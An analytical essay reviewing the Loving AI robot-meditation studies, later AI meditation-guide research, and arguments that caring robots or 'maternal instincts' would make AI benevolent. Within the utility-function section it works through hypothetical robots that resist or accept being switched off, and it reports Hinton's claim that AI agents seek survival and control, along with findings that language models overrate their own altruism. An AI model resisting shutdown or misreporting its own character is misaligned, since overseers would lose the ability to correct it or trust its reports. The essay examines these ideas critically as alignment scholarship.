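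The study closest in subject comes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Hong Kong Science Park, where Loving AI had found its first volunteers. Fadelli (2023) describes how researchers there had robots guide walking meditation and loving-kindness meditation, a practice of directing goodwill toward oneself and others. *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) reports significant increases in openness and positive emotions. This fits the Loving AI results, but loving-kindness meditation is meant to produce such feelings whoever leads it. A registered trial listed by Veeva is designed to randomly assign 100 people to meditate daily with either a handheld robot or an audio-only app, which could separate the effect of the guide from that of the practice.

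Most newer AI guides have no body. In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues, 2025), 93 people rated 30-second mindfulness recordings. They accepted exercises written by ChatGPT and read by a modern AI voice about as readily as exercises written by psychotherapists and read by an actress. Older synthetic voices scored far lower. Sophia's voice in 2018 came from a text-to-speech system, so a voice-only guide might do better today than it did in Palo Alto.

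Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MindfulAgents*, tested whether an AI meditation guide helps more when it responds to the individual. Their 62 participants first followed a standard two-week course. For the next two weeks they could meditate as often as they liked, either with fixed AI-generated sessions or with a system that asked how they were and wrote a session to suit. People with the personalised system averaged 0.94 sessions a day, against 0.40 for the others, and their mindfulness scores improved more. Mood improved significantly within the personalised group (p = 0.005), but it did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.917), and neither did anxiety or sleep.

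### The Time Machine app

Mossbridge later studied unconditional love without a robot. In *Smartphone Time Machine*, Mossbridge, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested a web app with 96 paid users over at least 26 days. In one task, users recorded messages to their past and future selves and listened to them the next day "with love". In the other, they listened to inspirational quotes. Everyone did both tasks, and the software randomized the order.

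Scores for unconditional love rose by about 5% of the scale, or 0.41 times the standard deviation of the changes. This is close to the Palo Alto minimum of 0.48, but over weeks instead of minutes. One of the four questions was about how much unconditional love people felt toward the device they were using.

The study had no group that went without the app. Most of the improvement came early, whichever task people did first. Everyone had first attended an online meeting that included a guided meditation, and they could tell from the meeting which task interested the researchers most. Mossbridge and her colleagues thought it unlikely that people were merely trying to please them, but acknowledged that good rapport and generous pay might have produced a placebo effect.

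The results by group resemble those from Palo Alto. Unconditional love rose significantly among people who recorded messages first (p < 0.001), while the rise among those who began with quotes was borderline (p < 0.06). This time Mossbridge and colleagues reported a direct comparison of the two groups, which showed no significant difference (p > 0.15).

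## The argument that loving robots lead to benevolent AI

Loving AI measured its effects on people. Its leaders also hoped that robots like Sophia would help make advanced AI benevolent, meaning that the AI's own goals and conduct would favour human welfare. They and their colleagues gave four different reasons for this hope:

- Goertzel and colleagues argued in 2017 that using AI to improve people's lives is itself a form of AI ethics.
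- Goertzel and David Hanson argued that robots that spend time with people and bond with them will absorb human values and stay friendly.
- Arnaud Delorme suggested in 2020 that an AI could have unconditional love as its utility function, the quantity it acts to maximise.
- Mossbridge argued in 2023 that AI should train people's emotional intelligence before it becomes superintelligent.

A person could accept any one of these and reject the other three.

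### Using AI to do good

Goertzel and colleagues begin with the idea that people can use AI, like any advanced technology, for positive, negative or neutral purposes. A "proactive approach" to ethics then means deliberately building AI for positive uses. This argument needs only one further premise, that sessions with Sophia do people good, which the experiments at least aimed to test. But it treats AI as a tool, and a tool can do good without caring about the people it helps.

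The companion that Sophia's designers imagined for every person on the planet is harder to defend. They expected its owners to feel much better and to give more attention to activities that help others. The experiments cannot support that prediction, because each participant had only one short session. Years with such a companion might lead people to care more for others, as the designers intended, but might also reduce the time they spend with other people.

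A companion that everyone enjoyed could still do harm that a questionnaire about how loving people feel would not detect. Christian (2025) recalls E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small apartments, meet by hologram and rely on a machine for all their needs. According to *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), Christian thinks powerful AI could "spoil" people in this way, through a distorted kind of caregiving that makes them passive.

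### Robots that absorb human values

In an essay for Hanson Robotics, Goertzel wrote that he expects human-level AI to arrive whatever governments do, because it is so valuable and so many companies and open networks are working on it. Without human-like values, such an AI might do things that make sense to it but seem radically immoral to most people. He argues that these values are too complex for programmers to write down as rules. The two remaining options are to connect brains directly to computers, which may take a long time to become common, or to have AIs share people's lives.

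Sophia's eye contact, emotion recognition and mirroring are meant to make a robot seem worth bonding with, so that this sharing can happen. Goertzel imagines a home robot that watches a child react when the family cat drags in an injured bird, or a parent respond when one child hits another. The family might ask it to deal with the cat or advise the children. Millions of these robots would pool what they learned in an online "mindcloud". He thinks a phone app would do this less well, since a phone spends much of its time in a pocket and cannot pick things up to inspect them.

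He is probably right that nobody can reduce human values to a short list of rules. But in the example of the bird, the girl might cry while her brother is fascinated and their father says that this is what cats do. A robot could record all three reactions and still not know which one to learn from.

Goertzel's other example has the same problem. An elderly patient phones a relative with a delusional story, and a nurse asks the robot to explain calmly and firmly what is real. He writes that the AI will learn about human values from both the patient and the nurse. But the AI has to give the nurse's view more weight here, and perhaps less if the patient were refusing a treatment. Goertzel wants robots to learn from "ethically-more-advanced humans", so somebody has to decide who those humans are.

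Knowing what people value is also different from wanting them to have it. A con man may understand his victims' hopes very well. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, changing which outcomes count as harm makes no difference to what it learns. Living with a family would supply the inputs, but somebody would still have to make the robot's objective depend on how the family fares.

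Alignment research provided a third route. Christian describes how it moved from hand-coding behaviour to designing rewards, then to learning from demonstrations and from people's judgements about which results they prefer. Learning from preferences requires neither a brain implant nor a household robot.

Goertzel calls the Loving AI sessions "a step in this direction" and cites their statistically significant benefit to participants. But Sophia followed written rules, and the published accounts describe no process by which participants changed its values. Goertzel told Quartz that Sophia stores everything it hears "for potential future use", but this does not show that it learned from the conversations.

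Hanson's version of the argument is about loyalty. At the public session in Hong Kong, he predicted that "genius machines" would eventually be out of control and asked how to make them safe. He argued that locking them in a server farm and treating them like slaves would not make them friendly, and that if they escaped, "we might turn on them and they might turn on us". He proposed that face-to-face contact would prevent this.

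The argument assumes that an AI would resent captivity and grow fond of company, as a person might. The experiments offer some evidence that people come to like the robot, but none that it returns their affection. One-sided affection could even reduce safety, because people who love a robot may hesitate to switch it off.

### Love as a utility function

Delorme asks readers to imagine a robot whose goal is to do the housework. If guests arrive with curious children, the robot might push or even hurt a child who gets in its way. An off-switch could let people stop the robot, but its goal also affects how it treats the switch. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose finishing the housework is worth 10 points to the robot.

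| Points for being switched off | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tries to stop anyone from pressing the switch |
| 15 | Presses the switch itself as soon as it can |
| 10 | Has no preference |

Delorme doubts that indifference would last. He argues that AI systems that copy themselves would probably not pass the trait down, because it does not benefit their "offspring". Indifference also needs constant adjustment. For example, once half the housework is done, only 5 points remain to be earned, so a reward of 10 would make the robot go straight to the switch.

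He suggests giving the AI unconditional love instead, which he describes as wanting people to be truly happy and at peace without trying to control them. A loving robot would let people switch it off if they saw danger, and would switch itself off if it realised it was unreliable. But his point about offspring applies here too. If copies that resist being switched off spread more widely, they will outcompete robots that accept it out of love, just as they outcompete indifferent ones.

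Love alone would not ensure that the robot lets people switch it off either. Suppose the robot now cares only about the family. It values a clean house for them at 10 and an injury to a child at −100, and it puts the chance of an injury at 1%. The expected value of continuing to clean is 10 − 1 = 9, while the value of being off is 0. If a parent reaches for the switch, the robot's love for the family gives it a reason to resist, because it believes they will be better off if it continues.

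If the robot takes the parent's alarm as evidence that it has missed something, it might raise its estimate of the risk of injury to 20%. Carrying on is then worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot gives way. If it instead cared twice as much about the child but still put the risk at 1%, carrying on would be worth 8, and it would not give way. The robot's choice here depends mostly on whether it accepts that the parent may know better. Delorme includes this condition when he says that the AI would act "if it realizes it is not reliable", but he does not explain how love would produce that realisation.

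A programmer would also have to specify whom the robot loves and what it wants for them. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* points out that drug cartels care about their operations just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. The programmer would also need a way to measure whether people are "truly happy and at peace." If the robot judged happiness with an emotion classifier like Sophia's, it could score well by making people smile at the camera.

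An act that seems loving toward one person may reduce another's well-being. Mossbridge raised this problem in an interview for *Can A Robot Teach You To Love?* (Baer, 2017) and said, "We don't know the answer either." She added that such cases almost never come up. That may be true for a meditation guide alone with one person, but a household robot looking after two children would often face them.

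Mossbridge also said that loving people unconditionally allows for anger at them and doesn't require approving of unethical acts. A robot that loved in this way would need some standard of what is unethical. Delorme hoped to avoid relying on such a standard, because human morality is vague and open to interpretation. He suggested that love might amount to the belief that "all is one", which an AI could treat as a fact about the world instead of a goal. But a belief does not by itself rank actions, so a robot that believed it, the child and a vase were all one would still need a reason to catch the child first.

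Delorme acknowledges that nobody knows whether unconditional love can be programmed, and says that Mossbridge was working on this. The software the team described in 2018 had more ordinary goals, such as completing part of a conversation. The team reported no test of how the software would respond to being switched off.

### Training people first

In a 2023 Big Think article, Mossbridge proposed using AI to improve people before AI becomes too powerful. She had told Baer in 2017 that a tool for teaching unconditional love would make people more likely to use technology to help than to hurt. This argument best fits what the project built, because it requires Sophia to change people but not to love them.

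The argument requires the change to last and to affect how people behave. In the experiments, participants reported how they felt immediately after one session. Emotional intelligence is a set of skills, such as recognising and managing emotions, and someone can feel full of love without having improved at either.

The training would also have to reach the people who build and govern AI, and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in October 2026 that AI could plausibly surpass humans at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. Kinder developers might take more care over an AI's goals, but they would still need to know how to give it good ones.

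### Affection, gender and trust

Baer raised the concern that people can become fond of Sophia while Sophia cannot return the feeling. Mossbridge replied with a story about her pet lizard. She feels that the lizard loves her, though she rationally assumes that to the lizard she is "a blur that gives her crickets". Holding the lizard on her chest still feels good. She added that Hanson likes to leave the gears in his robots' heads uncovered so that people remember they are talking to a robot.

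This is a good answer if the aim is to make people feel loved. Mossbridge described the participants' experiences as "real feelings, from clearly artificial intelligence", and a person's feelings can be real whatever prompts them. But accepting this answer means giving up any claim that the robot is benevolent, because people can enjoy a robot's company without trusting it to look after anyone.

Machines might eventually have emotions of their own. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, argues that some emotions, such as anger, depend essentially on judgements, so a machine with general intelligence could have them without bodily feelings. Sophia did not have general intelligence. The team had extended OpenCog with a theory that treats emotions as changes in how a system perceives, thinks and acts. Goertzel and colleagues put "experience" in quotation marks when applying it to the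 robots.

Baer also worried that a female robot would encourage people to sexualise or infantilise women. Mossbridge, the project leader, said that participants had respected Sophia and found it intelligent, kind and wise, but this was her impression, and the published results include no measure of it. At the public event in Hong Kong, before the meditation, a visitor asked Sophia whether it could meet the needs of a sexual relationship. The robot said no and added that people would be surprised how often it was asked. Respect also doesn't remove the whole problem, because a patient woman who listens to everyone and never needs anything is a stereotype too.

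Mossbridge herself has warned that mirroring can manipulate people's trust. A company could sell things to people through a robot that makes them feel seen. Goertzel complains in his essay that the AI industry is mainly concerned with "salesmanship or surveillance", yet his plan would put millions of watching, listening robots into homes and offices and connect them to a shared network. He argues that a decentralised network would be hard for any government or corporation to take over. That might limit who controls the data, but the robots would still collect it from people who had come to trust them.

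### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton has made a more prominent proposal for an AI that cares about people. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his speech at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton argued that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He said developers should give them "maternal instincts" rather than try to dominate them, because a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He expects most caring AIs would not want to remove the instinct, since they would not want us to die.

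This proposal concerns the AI's own motives, which the Loving AI experiments did not examine. It also differs from Delorme's idea of love. Delorme wanted a love that does not constrain anyone, but a mother constrains her toddler when she takes scissors away from him or refuses to let him decide when she should stop looking after him. An AI with a mother's instincts might overrule people while protecting them.

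Critics question the biology behind the analogy with maternal instinct. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether such an instinct exists. TechCentral.ie endorses the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. It adds that the metaphor is popular because engineers have no satisfying answer to the problem of control. Thagard's objection weakens the analogy, since human mothers are poor evidence of what a computer can do, but it does not rule out a machine that reliably protects people for other reasons. Balogh, for instance, aims for a disposition that is "instinct-like only in function".

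In November 2025 someone asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun, and he answered, "Not really." Balogh's paper, published a year later, tests a version of it in a tiny simulated world. A "mother" network trains a "child" network, which earns points for its own task while simulated people sometimes ask for water. The child must serve them within two steps, and the water may be poisoned. The effect on the person has a fixed score of 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a missed request and 0 for poisoning.

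The child learns to score actions by their later effects as well as their immediate ones. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the child harms nobody yet by carrying on with its own task, but it leaves too little time to help safely, so only replacing the water gets a passing score. If at least one action passes, a veto blocks every action that scores below one half. The child's own reward then decides among the remaining actions.

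The veto is needed because a large reward could otherwise outweigh a low care score. If the system multiplied reward by care score, an action worth 1,000 points with a score of 0.2 would beat one worth 100 points with a perfect score. With the veto and protected learning, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, and they completed 270 episodes of a speech task without a harmful word. These guarantees apply to small worlds that the designer has fully described. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, as Hinton expects his AI mothers to do.

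In October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would survive once the AI could modify its own code. A month earlier, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that the main concern of present AIs is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

### Compassion in language models

Other researchers have begun to test whether instructions or training can make language models more compassionate. The work closest to Loving AI in vocabulary is by Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. They propose four principles, mostly from Buddhism:

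- mindfulness, or continuous attention to one's own processes;
- emptiness, the recognition that goals and beliefs are provisional;
- non-duality, which loosens the boundary between self and others;
- boundless care for the flourishing of all beings.

They sketch the principles in mathematics taken from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts and revises its beliefs so as to minimise a quantity called free energy. For emptiness, they write:

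F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / (p(o|s) p(s)^α) ] ds

Here q(s) represents the system's current beliefs about the state of the world, p(o|s) is how likely its observations are in each state, and p(s) represents its prior beliefs and goals. The number α sets how heavily the system relies on those priors. A lower α should make it less likely to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, but could also weaken a prior commitment to care. Laukkonen and colleagues give care its own parameter, which puts extra weight on other beings' distress, though somebody would still have to define distress. They also accept that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to produce benevolent motives, the same gap as in Delorme's "all is one".

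Their experiment was much simpler. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reflect on the principles while answering 100 prompts from AILuminate, a set of requests designed to elicit harmful answers. Another language model graded the answers. Most of the six versions of the instructions scored significantly better than ordinary prompting. This shows that the instructions can make answers safer, but not that the model would care about anyone without them.

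Language models are already good at sounding caring. In *HEART* (2026), which compared humans and models in emotional support conversations, some models surpassed the average human in perceived empathy. But the study concludes that models reproduce the form of empathy more faithfully than its function, and that humans use a wider range of strategies and show more moral sensitivity. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly found that models did well on psychological tests of cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) but scored significantly below humans on affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

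A model's description of its own character may not match its behavior. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with the choices they made between two options. Three-quarters of the models rated themselves as significantly more altruistic than their choices showed.

Training can change the choices an AI makes, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small language model on about 3,000 invented documents that associated helpful AI with compassion toward animals. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent institutions take into account, without ever telling the model to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison is not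 quite fair, because the first model was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. The first model's compassion also extended to humans, whom the documents had not covered. Its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested which kinds of later training weaken the effects of compassion training. A model trained for compassion scored 60.2% on 30 questions about animals. Its score fell to 35.7% after further training to be helpful. Further training in coding instead left it at 65.2%, not significantly different from the original score.
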